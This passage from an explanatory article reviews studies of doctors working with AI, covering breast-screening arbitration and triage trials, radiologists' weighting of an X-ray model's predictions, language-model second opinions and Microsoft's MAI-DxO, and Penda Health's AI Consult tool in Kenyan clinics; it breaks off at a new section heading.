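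The arbitrators overruled the AI on 2,307 (74%) of the 3,124 women without cancer whom it had wrongly flagged. They also overruled it on 93 women who did have cancer. Of those cancers, 13 had been found at the original screening, 28 were interval cancers and 52 were found at the next round.

Overall, 96% of these overrides were right, which would easily pass the test of Human Correction. But about 93% of all the arbitration cases concerned women without cancer, so a panel that dismissed every case would also have been right most of the time. The 96% figure also gives equal weight to a needless recall and a missed cancer. The arbitrators spared about 25 healthy women a recall for each cancer they dismissed, and some women would think that a bad trade-off.

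It isn't clear how many of the 93 women an earlier recall would have helped. Experts had marked the true position of the cancer in 84 of the cases. In 36 of these, the AI had marked only areas without cancer, so arbitrators who checked those areas were correct to see nothing there. In 24 cases it had marked only the cancer, and in most of the rest it had marked the cancer along with other areas. Even if the women had been recalled, further tests might have found nothing three years before the cancer showed up at screening.

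Still, arbitrators dismissed at least 24 cancers that the AI had marked cleanly. One likely reason is that they had information the AI lacked. This AI did not use earlier scans, but three quarters of the 93 women had one, compared with about half of all the women in the AI version's arbitration cases. The arbitrators may have been reassured if an area had looked the same three years before. This resembles a broken-leg case, except that the extra information sometimes misled them.

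The display can't have helped either, because the arbitrators saw only boxes around the areas the AI had marked, not the score it calculated for each one. They could not tell a mark that the software rated as highly suspicious from one that barely crossed the threshold, so they lacked the confidence signal that made the image-sorting pairs of Steyvers and colleagues work. Misplaced boxes probably lowered their trust further. The dismissed cancers had an average of 1.27 misplaced boxes, compared with 0.52 for women with cancer overall. Only one of the 22 readers had used AI before. In a survey afterwards, 15 of the 21 who responded said they "somewhat trusted" it, the second-lowest of five options.

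Warren and colleagues suggest showing confidence scores, letting the AI use earlier scans and telling readers how past cases turned out. They also mention sending women straight to recall when the AI's confidence score is very high. That would catch some of the missed cancers, but arbitrators would lose control over those cases.

Replacing the second reader with AI also halved the number of ordinary reads, or cut it by 46% after allowing for the 8.7% of women whose scans the AI could not handle, for instance because of implants. But more cases went to arbitration. At the centre that arbitrates only disagreements, the number rose from 891 to 2,158. At the other, which already sent every proposed recall to arbitration, it rose from 2,558 to 3,125. Part of the reason may be that the second human reader at both centres could see the first reader's opinion, while the AI could not, and a more independent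 reader disagrees more often.

Warren and colleagues estimated savings in reading time of 36% and 44% at the two centres, assuming that an arbitration takes five times as long as an ordinary read. Their published counts imply a saving of only about a third at each centre, close to the 32% that Kelly and colleagues calculated across five services on the same assumption.

### GEMINI: the AI reopens a closed case

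An AI can also be used after people have read the scans. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (de Vries, Lip and colleagues, 2026) describes GEMINI, in which two readers in Aberdeen and, where needed, an arbitration panel made their usual decision without seeing the AI's output. If they had decided against a recall and the AI recommended one, two or three people looked at the scan again. The AI could not overturn a decision to recall.

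Among 10,889 women, the AI sent 1,345 cases back for another review. The reviewers recalled 55 of these women, 11 of whom had cancer. Normal reading had found 106 cancers, so the extra review raised detection by 10.4%. Seven of the 11 cancers were invasive, and three of the other four were high-grade. Four of the 11 had already been through arbitration, and the reviewers changed the service's earlier decision after looking again with the AI's marks in view.

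These 11 cancers are better evidence than a simulated gain because they came from actual recalls of women whom the service had already cleared. Finding each cancer took about 122 reviews and five recalls. Most reviews (63%) took half a minute or less. On its own, the extra review increased the workload by 6% and recalls by 11.3%.

To offset this, de Vries and colleagues simulated a second change, in which the AI replaced the second reader whenever the AI and the first reader both classified a scan as normal. With both changes, human reads would fall by 31%, detection would still be 10.4% higher, and recalls would be about the same. The 31% assumes that one person reviews each reopened case, but the actual service used two or three, which would reduce the saving to 25% or 19%. The simulation also assumes that first readers would work in the same way if they knew that nobody else might look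 at the scan. Arbitration lowered the gains that Kelly and colleagues had calculated, which is a reason for some caution about simulated behaviour.

GEMINI found extra cancers and the London study found hardly any, but the two studies differ in too many ways, including the AI they used, to show that reopening cases works better than giving the AI a second reader's vote. Their arbitrators may have behaved similarly. In GEMINI, they dismissed 1,290 of the 1,345 reopened cases, over half of them because the area had not changed since an earlier scan. This was also a likely reason for dismissing cancers in London. The London researchers could count the dismissed cancers because they had 39 months of follow-up. GEMINI's three-year follow-up was not yet available when de Vries and colleagues published, so nobody could tell how many of the 1,290 women had a cancer that the AI had correctly flagged.

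### Scans that no person reads

In all of these studies, at least one person read every scan. More than 99% of scans show no cancer that readers can find, so the obvious way to save more time is deferral, in which the AI clears the least suspicious scans by itself and passes the rest to people.

Sossavi and colleagues review several studies of the idea published up to January 2024. All of them replayed past screenings and worked out what would have happened. Three of them give a sense of the range:

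| Past screenings | What the AI did alone | Cancers found per 1,000, with AI and without | Women recalled, with AI and without |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14,772 in Sweden | Cleared about half | 8.19 and 8.60 | 2.81% and 3.60% |
| 114,421 in Denmark | Cleared the lowest scores and recalled the highest | 6.81 and 6.91 | 2.06% and 2.53% |
| 26,540 in the United States | Cleared scans below a cut-off | 6.48 and 6.52 | 6.43% and 7.15% |

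Detection fell in all three, as expected, because clearing a scan in a replay can lose a cancer that a radiologist found but can't add one. The AI would have missed about six of these cancers in Sweden, eleven in Denmark and one in the United States. In return, over 100 Swedish women, over 500 Danish women and nearly 200 American women would have avoided a recall, and radiologists would have had far fewer scans to read. Sossavi and colleagues calculate that triage as a whole leaves detection about the same, but that average includes MASAI, so it doesn't show whether clearing scans without a radiologist is safe.

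Chae (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening*, describes a more recent Norwegian study of 30,724 past examinations. If people had read only the scans that the AI rated as high-risk, they would have had about 70% less to read and would have missed 2.7% of the cancers found at screening.

The loss depends heavily on the score a scan must reach before someone reads it. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* found that the newer version of one AI gave its top score of 10 to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, compared with 87.1% for the older version. A service that used the newer version and read only the scans scored 10 would have missed the other 6.5%. Both versions gave the top score to about 45% of interval cancers, so more than half of those would have gone unread. Radiologists had missed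 these cancers too, but leaving the scans unread would remove any chance of finding them at screening.

Two arguments for letting AI clear scans are fairly strong. The first is that radiologists could spend their limited time on harder scans instead of ones that almost never show cancer. Warren and colleagues cite a 30% shortfall of radiologists in the UK, forecast to reach 40% by 2028. If AI alone loses one cancer in 26,540 screenings, as in the American replay, a service might well save more lives by using radiologists' time elsewhere. The second is that fewer women would be recalled needlessly.

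The best argument against using AI in breast screening is that it could make mistakes nobody would notice. In 2023, Kelly and colleagues ran Google's AI on scans from 9,266 women at 12 London screening sites, without letting it affect their care. They had set its threshold using scans from 2016. At the two services involved, the AI marked 11.3% and 12.3% of women for recall, while the first human readers marked 3.8% and 5.3%. After about two weeks the researchers adjusted the threshold, and the AI's rates fell to 6.7% and 10%. Newer X-ray machines may partly explain the high rates, since the AI had also recalled more women scanned on a newer model in the older data.

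That error was easy to spot because the AI recalled too many women and people were reading the same scans. If a new machine instead made the scores too low, in a service where nobody reads low-scoring scans, staff would see fewer recalls and less work, and might notice nothing wrong until interval cancers began to appear months or years later. A service could guard against this by having radiologists read a random sample of the cleared scans, but because cancers are so rare, the sample would have to be large, which would use up some of the time saved. Reading the sample might also help limit any loss of skill among radiologists who otherwise saw few ordinary scans.

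### What EDITH will test

The UK trial EDITH, short for Early Detection using Information Technology in Health, compares the AI as a reader with the AI as a sorter. It began in November 2026, with £10 million of funding according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026). The plan in ISRCTN's *Artificial intelligence to help healthcare professionals detect cancer* (2025), the trial's public registration, is to include 660,000 women at about 30 centres. Chance determines which of three arrangements a centre uses on a given clinic day:

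- Two people read each scan, as now.
- One person reads the scan, and the AI replaces the second reader.
- The AI sorts the scans first. One person reads those with a low score and two people read those with a high score, knowing the AI's result. Scans with a very high score always go to arbitration.

People settle any disagreement in all three. According to the registration, at least two human experts will make the final decisions about cancer detection. This presumably refers to recalls, because a second person may not read a scan that one reader and the AI both classify as normal.

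Before the main trial begins, each centre may run the AI alongside its two usual readers for a short period. University of Warwick's *Participant Information Sheet* (2026) explains that this lets staff get used to the AI's results. The London arbitrators had little chance to do this. Women can opt out of having AI analyse their scans.

To count as an improvement, an AI arrangement must find at least one more cancer per 1,000 women than double reading, a target based on MASAI, and lead to no more than two extra recalls per 1,000. The researchers will first analyse these two outcomes before they have complete figures for interval cancers. Early results, like MASAI's, could therefore leave open whether the extra cancers needed finding.

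The later analysis should be more informative because it will follow women for more than three years or through a second screening, which would show whether earlier detection leaves fewer cancers to find in the next round. EDITH is also much larger than MASAI. In Kelly and colleagues' data, about 2.9 per 1,000 women had interval cancers, which would mean over 600 in a group of 220,000. A rough calculation that ignores the grouping of women by clinic day suggests that, with that many cases, a real fall of 12% would be just about distinguishable from chance. If recruitment ends in November 2028 as planned, the full three-year follow-up can't be complete before late 2031.

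A person reads every scan in EDITH, so the trial won't test whether an AI can safely clear scans on its own. Towards the end, the researchers will run several companies' AI systems on mammograms the trial has collected, without affecting anyone's care. That should provide the AI-alone scores that MASAI lacked, to compare with the results of people and AI working together.

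## Diagnosis: doctors who are shown the AI's answer

In the breast-screening trials, the AI cast a vote or helped decide how many people read a scan. In most other diagnosis, a doctor sees the AI's answer and then makes the decision. Experiments show that even when the AI is more accurate than most of the doctors using it, their diagnoses often improve less than they should, and sometimes not at all.

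### 227 radiologists and a chest X-ray model

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) asked 227 professional radiologists to read chest X-rays of past patients from Stanford University's healthcare system. Each X-ray came in one of four ways: alone, with the patient's clinical history, with an AI's predictions, or with both. The history included the treating doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results. The AI was CheXpert, an image-recognition model trained on 224,316 labelled X-rays. It used only the image to estimate the probability of each possible finding. The radiologists gave their own probability for each finding and said whether the patient needed treatment or follow-up. The main analysis covers two broad findings: cloudy patches in the lungs, and abnormalities of the heart and the middle of the chest.

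Most of the radiologists (159) read 60 patients' cases, 15 in each of the four ways. Another 33 read the same 60 cases in all four ways, at least two weeks apart so that they would forget the earlier readings. The remaining 35 read 50 cases without the AI and then again with it. The repeated readings show how the AI changed a radiologist's mind about a particular patient.

Many chest conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers used the average judgement of five experienced chest specialists as the right answer. The specialists had both the X-ray and the patient's history. If they and the AI made the same errors, the experiment could not have detected them.

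The AI agreed with the specialists more closely than 78% of the radiologists did. Given one patient with a finding and one without, it assigned the higher probability to the patient with the finding 85% of the time. A formula that combined a radiologist's estimate with the AI's would have been right 88% of the time, so synergy was possible.

When radiologists saw the AI's predictions, their estimates moved about 18% closer to the AI's but, on average, no closer to the specialists', and they took 4% longer. Seeing the clinical history did help, reducing their error by 4%. The radiologists therefore had useful information that the AI lacked, and the AI read the images better than most of them, yet combining the two did not improve accuracy on average.

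On average, the gains and losses from using the AI cancelled out. Radiologists did better with the AI when it was confident that a finding was absent, and worse when it gave an intermediate probability. They also did better on cases where they had been unsure, and worse where they had been confident that nothing was wrong. Simple distrust doesn't explain this, because they had seen the AI's track record and 50 example cases, and only 16% said afterwards that they considered it inaccurate.

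### Two mistakes in weighing the AI's answer

Agarwal and colleagues compare the radiologists with someone who updates their beliefs by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for combining evidence. It is easiest to follow in odds, where a probability of 50% is odds of 1 to 1 and 80% is odds of 4 to 1:

odds after seeing the AI = (own odds)^d × (strength of the AI's evidence)^b

The strength of the evidence is how many times more often the AI gives this output for patients with the condition than for patients without it. For someone who weighs everything correctly, b (the weight on the AI's evidence) and d (the weight on their own view) are both 1. The researchers estimated that the radiologists' d was 0.88, close to the right weight, but their b was only 0.26.

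Suppose 20% of patients have a condition, which is odds of 1:4. A radiologist looks at an X-ray and puts the probability at 50%, and so does the AI. The AI's evidence has moved its odds from 1:4 to 1:1, a factor of four. If that evidence is independent of the radiologist's, it should also multiply the radiologist's odds by four, from 1:1 to 4:1, which is a probability of 80%. Averaging the two estimates would give 50%. A radiologist who gives the AI's evidence a weight of 0.26 multiplies the odds by only about 1.4 and reaches 59%.

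This is under-weighting, and it could not have done harm by itself, because a radiologist who adjusts too little in the right direction still does better than one who never saw the AI's answer. The harm came from radiologists also treating the AI's evidence as independent of their own, when both were based on the same X-ray.

In another made-up example, 200 of 1,000 patients have the condition. The radiologist finds 300 of the X-rays suspicious, and half of those patients have it. The AI puts the probability at 30% for 150 patients, divided as follows:

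| | Patients the AI puts at 30% | Of whom have the condition |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologist is suspicious | 100 | 40 |
| Radiologist is not suspicious | 50 | 5 |
| All | 150 | 45 |

The AI's figure of 30% is correct for the 150 patients as a whole. It is above the average of 20%, so it looks like evidence for the condition, with a strength of about 1.7. A suspicious radiologist who starts at 50% and treats the figure as fresh evidence would raise their estimate to 63%, or to about 53% with a weight of 0.26. But only 40% of the patients in the first row have the condition, so the radiologist should have lowered their estimate. For an X-ray that already looks suspicious, 30% is a fairly low score and should be mildly reassuring.

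The real radiologists made this mistake. When the AI's probability was between 20% and 60%, they raised their estimates on average, although correct weighting would have lowered them. The researchers also sorted the readings by how ignoring the overlap would affect them. Error, the distance between the radiologist's probability and the specialists' verdict (0 or 1), averaged about 0.22.

| Effect of ignoring the overlap | Share of readings | Change in error with the AI |
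|---|---|---|
| Radiologist moves the right way, and not too far | 25.1% | −0.095 |
| Radiologist moves the right way, but perhaps too far | 52.4% | +0.032 |
| Radiologist moves the wrong way | 22.5% | +0.042 |

The three groups' changes almost exactly cancel once each group's share is taken into account. According to the researchers' model, correct weighting would have reduced error in all three groups, by roughly a third overall.

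The two mistakes probably aren't the whole explanation. A model that includes both predicts the direction of all three changes but greatly underestimates their size. It predicts a fall of 0.018 in the first group, where the real fall was 0.095, and almost no harm in the second. Still, it fits the radiologists' answers better than models in which the radiologists allow for the overlap. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) also describes radiologists under-weighting the AI in these data. In *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration*, Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026) similarly conclude from theory that when people treat AI advice as independent, the amount of information they share with the AI helps determine whether the advice improves or impairs their decisions.

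Practice might correct these mistakes, since the radiologists had used this AI for at most a few sessions. The hospital radiologists in Goldsmith-Pinkham's study were rejecting far fewer of the AI's positive findings by the second year, though individual rates ranged from almost none to half. Patient mortality didn't change while each radiologist's monthly number of scans nearly doubled. That is reassuring about safety, but mortality is too blunt a measure to show whether the radiologists had learned which findings to reject.

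Radiologists also varied widely in the X-ray experiment, where 48% of them improved with the AI. Agarwal and colleagues note that neither experience nor unaided accuracy reliably predicts who benefits. They cite a 2026 analysis by Daniel Martin in which radiologists with a more realistic view of their own accuracy gained more. If that finding is confirmed, showing radiologists their own past errors might help more than giving them more information about the AI.

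### Giving each case to one or the other

If doctors are bad at combining the AI's prediction with their own judgment, a hospital could stop asking them to do it. Agarwal and colleagues calculated the best way to assign cases to the AI alone, a radiologist alone, or a radiologist who sees the AI's prediction. This is a form of deferral with a third option. They priced a radiologist's time at $10 a patient and counted a false alarm as half as bad as a missed finding, in line with the radiologists' own choices. They then varied the dollar cost of a missed finding.

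For cloudy patches in the lungs, the AI should decide almost every case if a miss costs less than $100. As the cost rises, radiologists take more of the uncertain cases, but even at very high costs they handle only about half, most of them without seeing the AI's prediction. Compared with having radiologists read everything unaided, the most accurate division of cases leads to fewer errors and saves $4.90 a patient. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that radiologists should "work next to as opposed to with AI".

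When the AI was confident that a finding was absent, its advice helped radiologists, but the AI alone did better still. When the AI was unsure, radiologists outperformed it, but seeing its answer made them worse. Showing them the answer was therefore not the best option in either kind of case. If radiologists weighed the AI's evidence correctly and a miss cost $10,000, the best arrangement would instead be to let the AI alone decide only 21% of cases and give the rest to radiologists who could see its prediction.

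The calculation treats one finding at a time, which probably makes dividing the work between AI and radiologists look better than it is. A radiologist who has to open an X-ray because the AI is unsure about the heart will see the lungs as well, so automating the decision about the lungs may save little time. Toma and Yusupov (2026), in *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, also object that if AI takes the routine cases, doctors are left with only the hardest ones and may lose the skills they need for them. The experiment couldn't test this because it used a fixed group of already skilled radiologists.

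Pranav Rajpurkar, who worked on the X-ray experiment, has proposed a less drastic approach, described in *Third annual transplant AI symposium* (Ramesh, Manickavel and colleagues, 2026). A system would compare the doctor's confidence with the AI's to determine whether to show the AI's answer. Showing it when the doctor was unsure and the AI was confident reduced errors by ten percentage points. The doctor would have to commit to an answer first, which takes time but records what the doctor thought unaided.

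### Predicting how an arrangement will perform

A hospital can't run a trial of every possible way of combining doctors and AI. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) develops a shortcut and tests it on members of the public, who judged online whether statements drawn from Wikipedia were true. Most of them looked things up. The AI was OpenAI's GPT-4o without internet access, and the researchers calibrated its probabilities.

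The method needs one curve, V(x), which gives the share of answers people get right when they see an AI probability of x. The AI alone is right with probability x or 1 − x, whichever is larger. At 90%, for example, it answers "true" and is right 90% of the time. Wherever V(x) is lower than the AI's accuracy, people would do better to copy the AI, so the system should decide those cases itself.

In the first stage, 1,501 participants each checked 30 statements with the AI's probability in view. When it was 50%, the AI could only guess, and people got 62% right. When it was below 33% or above 69%, people did worse than the AI they were looking at. From this curve the researchers predicted how accurate other arrangements would be:

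| Arrangement | Predicted accuracy |
|---|---|
| AI decides confident cases; people decide the rest and see its probability | 75.1% |
| AI decides confident cases; people decide the rest without it | 74.8% |
| People decide everything and see the AI's probability | 73.5% |
| AI decides everything | 73.3% |
| People decide everything and see one of three broad levels | 73.2% |
| People decide everything without the AI | 67.3% |

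The researchers then used new participants to test the five arrangements that involve people. Every result was within 1.6 percentage points of the prediction. The top two arrangements were statistically indistinguishable, so once the AI had handled the cases it was confident about, showing people its answer on the others added almost nothing. This agrees with the X-ray experiment.

Unlike the radiologists, the fact-checkers gained about six points from AI advice when they had to decide every case. One likely reason is that their information overlapped much less with the AI's. The radiologists looked at the same image as CheXpert, whereas the fact-checkers could search the web and their AI could not. When true and false statements were analyzed separately, the correlation between the fact-checkers' unaided estimates and the AI's was only 0.1 to 0.2.

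The fact-checkers also gave the AI too little influence, but for a different reason. They took its probability about as seriously as they should have but trusted their own information too much. Of the statements they called definitely false, 29% were true. They also spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI gave a probability of 100% than when it gave 50%. A hospital that wants its doctors to use AI better would need to know which problem its doctors have, because evidence that the AI is accurate won't help those who already believe it and are overconfident in their own judgment.

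The curve describes people, so the researchers could reuse it to estimate the results with a better AI. With GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the strongest models of mid-2026, the best arrangement still sends some statements to people, but it is negligibly more accurate than letting the AI decide everything. This estimate assumes that people respond to a given probability from the new model just as they did to one from GPT-4o. The curve also comes from members of the public checking Wikipedia, and doctors may respond differently. A hospital could draw the same kind of curve for its own doctors if it had records of what they decided after seeing an AI's probability and later learned the right answers.

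### Language models as a second opinion

Unlike an X-ray model that gives a doctor only a number, a language model can list possible diagnoses, explain the evidence for each and answer questions, which might make its advice easier to weigh. In the first well-known trial, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave 50 physicians written cases and let half of them use GPT-4 along with their usual resources. The physicians with the model scored 76% and those without it 74%, a difference that chance could easily explain, even though the model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it.

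One suggested explanation was that the physicians didn't know how to use the AI. Everett and colleagues addressed this possibility in a Stanford-led trial. They used the same cases and marking scheme, with a version of GPT-4 they had set up to work with doctors. The 70 doctors had an hour for up to six cases based on real patients. Twenty-seven could consult the AI from the start. The other 43 first wrote down their answers using ordinary resources such as Google and medical databases, then pasted them into the AI along with the case. The AI gave its own analysis, listed where it agreed and disagreed with the doctor, and commented on both views. The doctor then kept or revised the original answers.

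| | Average score |
|---|---|
| Doctors before seeing the AI | 75% |
| Doctors who got the AI's opinion second | 82% |
| Doctors who got the AI's opinion first | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

The first two rows describe the same doctors, and their improvement of about seven points is augmentation. Some of that improvement may have come from having a second chance to think about each case. But the doctors who used the AI from the start had no second chance and scored at least as well.

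The trial found no synergy. The AI alone had the highest average, but its score doesn't differ significantly from those of the doctors who used it. (The paper's abstract gives 90% instead of 87%.) The AI's score comes from only 30 responses, too few to show whether the doctors matched the AI or fell somewhat short of it.

These percentages are scores, not shares of correct diagnoses. Graders, who didn't know whose answers they were reading, awarded up to 19 points per case for plausible diagnoses, evidence for and against each one, the final diagnosis and the next steps. An AI that lists evidence makes some of those points easier to earn. The points for the final diagnosis and next steps are more informative, since these determine what happens to a patient. After seeing the AI's opinion, doctors improved on this part in 52 cases and got worse in 12, with 11 of those 12 dropping by a single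 point. Doctors who used the AI from the start scored 8.9 points higher on this part than the second-opinion group.

That last result is a problem for the usual advice that doctors should commit to an answer before looking at the AI's. Committing first preserves an independent opinion and lets researchers measure automation bias, but here it seems to have left doctors too attached to their own answers. It also gave the AI answers it could repeat, so some doctors may have received a poorer second opinion.

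A better way of working together may have helped fix what went wrong in 2024, but we can't tell from the later trial, because a third or more of its doctors already used generative AI frequently and it had no group using an ordinary chatbot for comparison. The trial does show that doctors can gain a good deal from a language model without adding anything measurable to what the model does alone.

### MAI-DxO and what a doctor can add

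Both trials gave the doctor and the AI a case description with the relevant history and test results already collected. Real diagnosis starts with a patient's complaint, and much of the skill lies in deciding what to ask and which tests to order. Toma and Yusupov cite an evaluation in which language models were weaker at listing possible diagnoses from incomplete information than at some later tasks. Doctors might therefore contribute most at the start of a diagnosis.

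Microsoft tested this stage directly in a study of MAI-DxO, published in *Science* in October 2026. In this system, several AI agents act as a panel of doctors who question a simulated patient, order tests and debate the diagnosis. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) reports that MAI-DxO correctly diagnosed 83% of very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, compared with 36% for generalist physicians who could use reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, MAI-DxO scored 80% and the physicians 47%.

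The Stack's *Microsoft says AI in a white jacket beats doctors' diagnoses by far* describes an earlier comparison, from 2025, in which 21 doctors scored 19.9% on the journal's cases. That result was easy to dismiss because Microsoft had barred the doctors from consulting search engines, textbooks or colleagues. The newer test is fairer because doctors could use reference materials, and the gap is still very large. The results also weaken Toma and Yusupov's argument that medical AI works reliably on common conditions but fails on rare ones. The journal's cases are difficult partly because they are unusual, and the AI's lead was larger on them than on the emergency cases.

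However, the doctors in the study were generalists. 凤凰网's *微软推出AI医疗诊断系统* (2026), a Chinese news report, notes that such difficult cases normally go to specialists or teams from several fields, whom the study didn't include. This matters less for the emergency cases, which are closer to what a generalist would see. The report also notes that much of the improvement came from the underlying AI models rather than from Microsoft's way of organising them, and that OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 produced the best results. OpenAI has since released stronger models, so the published scores may understate what such a system can do.

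The reported scores are for doctors alone and the AI alone, not for doctors using MAI-DxO. A rough calculation shows how hard it would be for a doctor using the AI to outperform the AI alone. If the AI gets 80 of 100 emergency cases right, the doctor gets 47, and their mistakes are unrelated, then only the AI is right in about 42 cases and only the doctor in about nine. Even a doctor who kept all nine of those right answers would have to accept the AI's answer in more than 33 of the 42 cases to do better than the AI alone.

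Doctors have rarely been that willing to change their minds. In the four clinical datasets where Campagner and colleagues found that an AI was more accurate than the doctors, doctors who were initially wrong adopted the AI's correct answer only 16% to 41% of the time. At those rates, the doctor with MAI-DxO would get between 54 and 64 cases right, well above 47 but well below 80. Doctors may accept a language model's reasoned answer more readily than a bare classification, as the Stanford-led trial suggests, but to reach 80 they would have to accept it about twice as often as the most willing of these groups did.

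A doctor could also contribute information instead of a competing diagnosis. In the X-ray experiment, the radiologists' advantage was the clinical history, which CheXpert couldn't use. That advantage has mostly gone, because a language model can read the same notes and laboratory results, and MAI-DxO can request them. The doctor may still notice things nobody has written down, such as how ill the patient looks, how the abdomen feels on examination, or a hesitation that suggests the patient is leaving something out. These could produce broken-leg cases, but a simulation built from written records can't show how often.

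If doctors add most by collecting information from patients, it would make sense for them to examine the patient and enter what they find before the AI gives its answer. They could still notice when the AI had misunderstood the findings. Asking them instead to approve or reject a finished diagnosis relies on the skill at which the AI now seems stronger.

Doctors might also be better at choosing treatment, but the MAI-DxO scores cover only diagnosis. The evaluation cited by Toma and Yusupov gives no particular reason to expect that they are, since some language models did relatively well on management. But it compared the models' performance on different tasks, so it doesn't settle whether doctors would choose better.

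EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) stresses that the simulation didn't measure patient outcomes, and reports that a hospital study is planned. That study could measure what doctors add if it recorded their diagnoses before they saw the AI's and scored the AI alone on the same patients. It would also need to let doctors pass on what they had seen and heard at the bedside, because that is the information most likely to make them useful.

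## Primary care: AI that interrupts, drafts or prescribes

Most of the diagnosis studies used written cases or old scans, so the doctors' answers affected no patients. In primary care, some AI systems are already used with real patients. At a group of clinics in Kenya, an AI reads clinicians' notes as they type and interrupts if it finds a problem. Google has built an AI that interviews the patient and drafts a plan for a doctor to approve later. In Utah, an AI renews some prescriptions without a doctor's approval. As the AI is given more authority, the person's role shrinks from making each decision to approving it, and then to checking a sample.

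### An AI that interrupts

Penda Health runs 16 clinics in and around Nairobi. Its patients mostly see clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma and work without a doctor beside them. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes AI Consult, a tool that uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to check the officers' work during a visit. OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis.

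An earlier version gave feedback only when a clinician clicked a button, and clinicians used it in about 60% of visits. The newer version runs whenever the clinician fills in the patient's complaint, notes, tests, diagnosis or medicines and moves to another field. Penda had first tried running it when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the clinician had often explained the plan to the patient, and changing the plan was awkward.

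The AI responds with one of three colours. A green tick means it found no problem. A yellow bell marks a moderate concern, which the clinician can open or ignore. A red alert is a pop-up for serious concerns. The clinician must acknowledge it before continuing, but can still leave the decision unchanged.

From late January to mid-April 2025, Penda gave the tool to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians at each of 15 clinics. For the other half, it ran silently and recorded the alerts they would have seen. Doctors who knew nothing about the AI then rated the notes from 5,666 of the nearly 40,000 visits. The table shows how much lower the error rate was among clinicians with the AI.

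| Type of error | First month | After coaching began |
|---|---|---|
| Taking the history | 17% lower | 32% lower |
| Choosing tests | 14% lower | 10% lower |
| Diagnosis | 6% lower | 16% lower |
| Treatment | 4% lower | 13% lower |

In the first month, clinicians often saw a red alert and changed nothing. Between 35% and 40% of visits ended with a red alert unresolved, whether or not the clinician could see it. Penda then had respected colleagues coach the clinicians and told each one how their rate of unresolved alerts compared with everyone else's. The rate fell to 20% among clinicians with the AI and stayed at 40% among those without it.

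Coaching probably helped, but it may not explain all of the improvement. Penda also fixed slow responses during the first month, and the confidence intervals for diagnosis and treatment errors in the two periods overlap. Most errors remained with the AI in use. The published figures imply that raters found a treatment error in about 57% of visits without the AI and 49% with it.

Some of the improvement may be better record-keeping, because the raters saw only the notes and clinicians with the AI wrote longer ones. Those clinicians also spent longer on each visit, a median of 16 minutes instead of 13.

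### Did patients do better?

A second trial at Penda looked at patients' health as well as the notes. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult and analysed 9,347 of their patients. Treatment counted as a failure if, within 14 days, the patient came back with the same symptoms, needed unplanned care elsewhere, or suffered a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis.

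Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other. After adjusting for differences between clinics and clinicians, the researchers estimated that the AI lowered the odds of failure by 23%, but the confidence interval ran from a 45% fall to an 8% rise. The trial therefore didn't show that the AI helped patients. It had enough patients to detect a halving of the failure rate, which is a lot to expect when treatment fails for only one patient in 50, so it could have missed a smaller benefit.

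The trial might have missed a benefit for two other reasons. It offered clinicians no extra incentives to follow the alerts, while the first study had relied on coaching and comparisons with colleagues. It also began four days after the first study ended, at many of the same clinics. During the first study, the share of visits in which the AI's first response was red had fallen from 45% to 35% among clinicians who had the tool. If those clinicians had learned to avoid common mistakes, some may have taken those habits into the second trial's control group.

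The notes did improve again. An expert panel reviewed 2,000 visits and rated the AI group's diagnoses and treatment plans more highly. But the trial found no difference in several decisions, such as whether clinicians used antibiotics correctly or diagnosed high blood pressure.

### What clinicians do with the alerts

Clinicians also have to filter out the AI's mistakes, and researchers have twice measured how well they do this. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, Agweyu, Mwanik and colleagues (2026) had doctors review 1,469 visits from 2024, when Penda used the earlier version. The AI had given harmful advice in 115 visits, and 67 of those recommendations ended up in the final notes, so the clinicians stopped fewer than half. But in 118 visits, a risk in the clinician's own initial notes was fully gone from the final ones.

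Penda's own audit of 100 visits with the earlier version found no unsafe advice. The later reviewers found about eight cases per 100 visits, so the two sets of reviewers probably had different standards.

By the 2025 trial, the bigger problem was good advice that clinicians didn't follow. Experts reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged the advice at least mostly safe and appropriate in 92% of them, and unsafe or inappropriate to some degree in 4%. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 20% of cases, partly in 57% and not at all in 23%. The experts thought the clinician's response was justified in 28% of cases. Clinicians often under-weighted the advice, although they were treating real patients and may have known things that weren't in the notes.

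More coaching might help, but the number of unresolved red alerts is a crude target. In the first study, raters found a diagnostic error in 46% of visits that ended with a red alert about the diagnosis, compared with 21% of those that ended with a green tick. The alerts were informative, but the diagnosis was acceptable in over half of the red cases, so a clinic that pressed staff to clear every alert would sometimes push them to abandon a sound decision.

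Ignoring an alert can be far worse. An infant with a fever and low oxygen died during the first month of the earlier study, after the AI had produced several red alerts recommending oxygen and another check of the child's breathing. Korom and colleagues could not tell whether the clinician saw the alerts, because the pop-ups were still unreliable.

AI Consult may be most useful when it prompts the clinician to go back to the patient. Michigan Public (2026) describes a clinical officer named Njeri who heard a sign of a heart defect through a stethoscope while examining an infant. A specialist confirmed the diagnosis. Njeri credits AI Consult with a finding she would otherwise have missed, but the tool could not listen to the infant's heart and needed her to do so.

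### An AI that drafts

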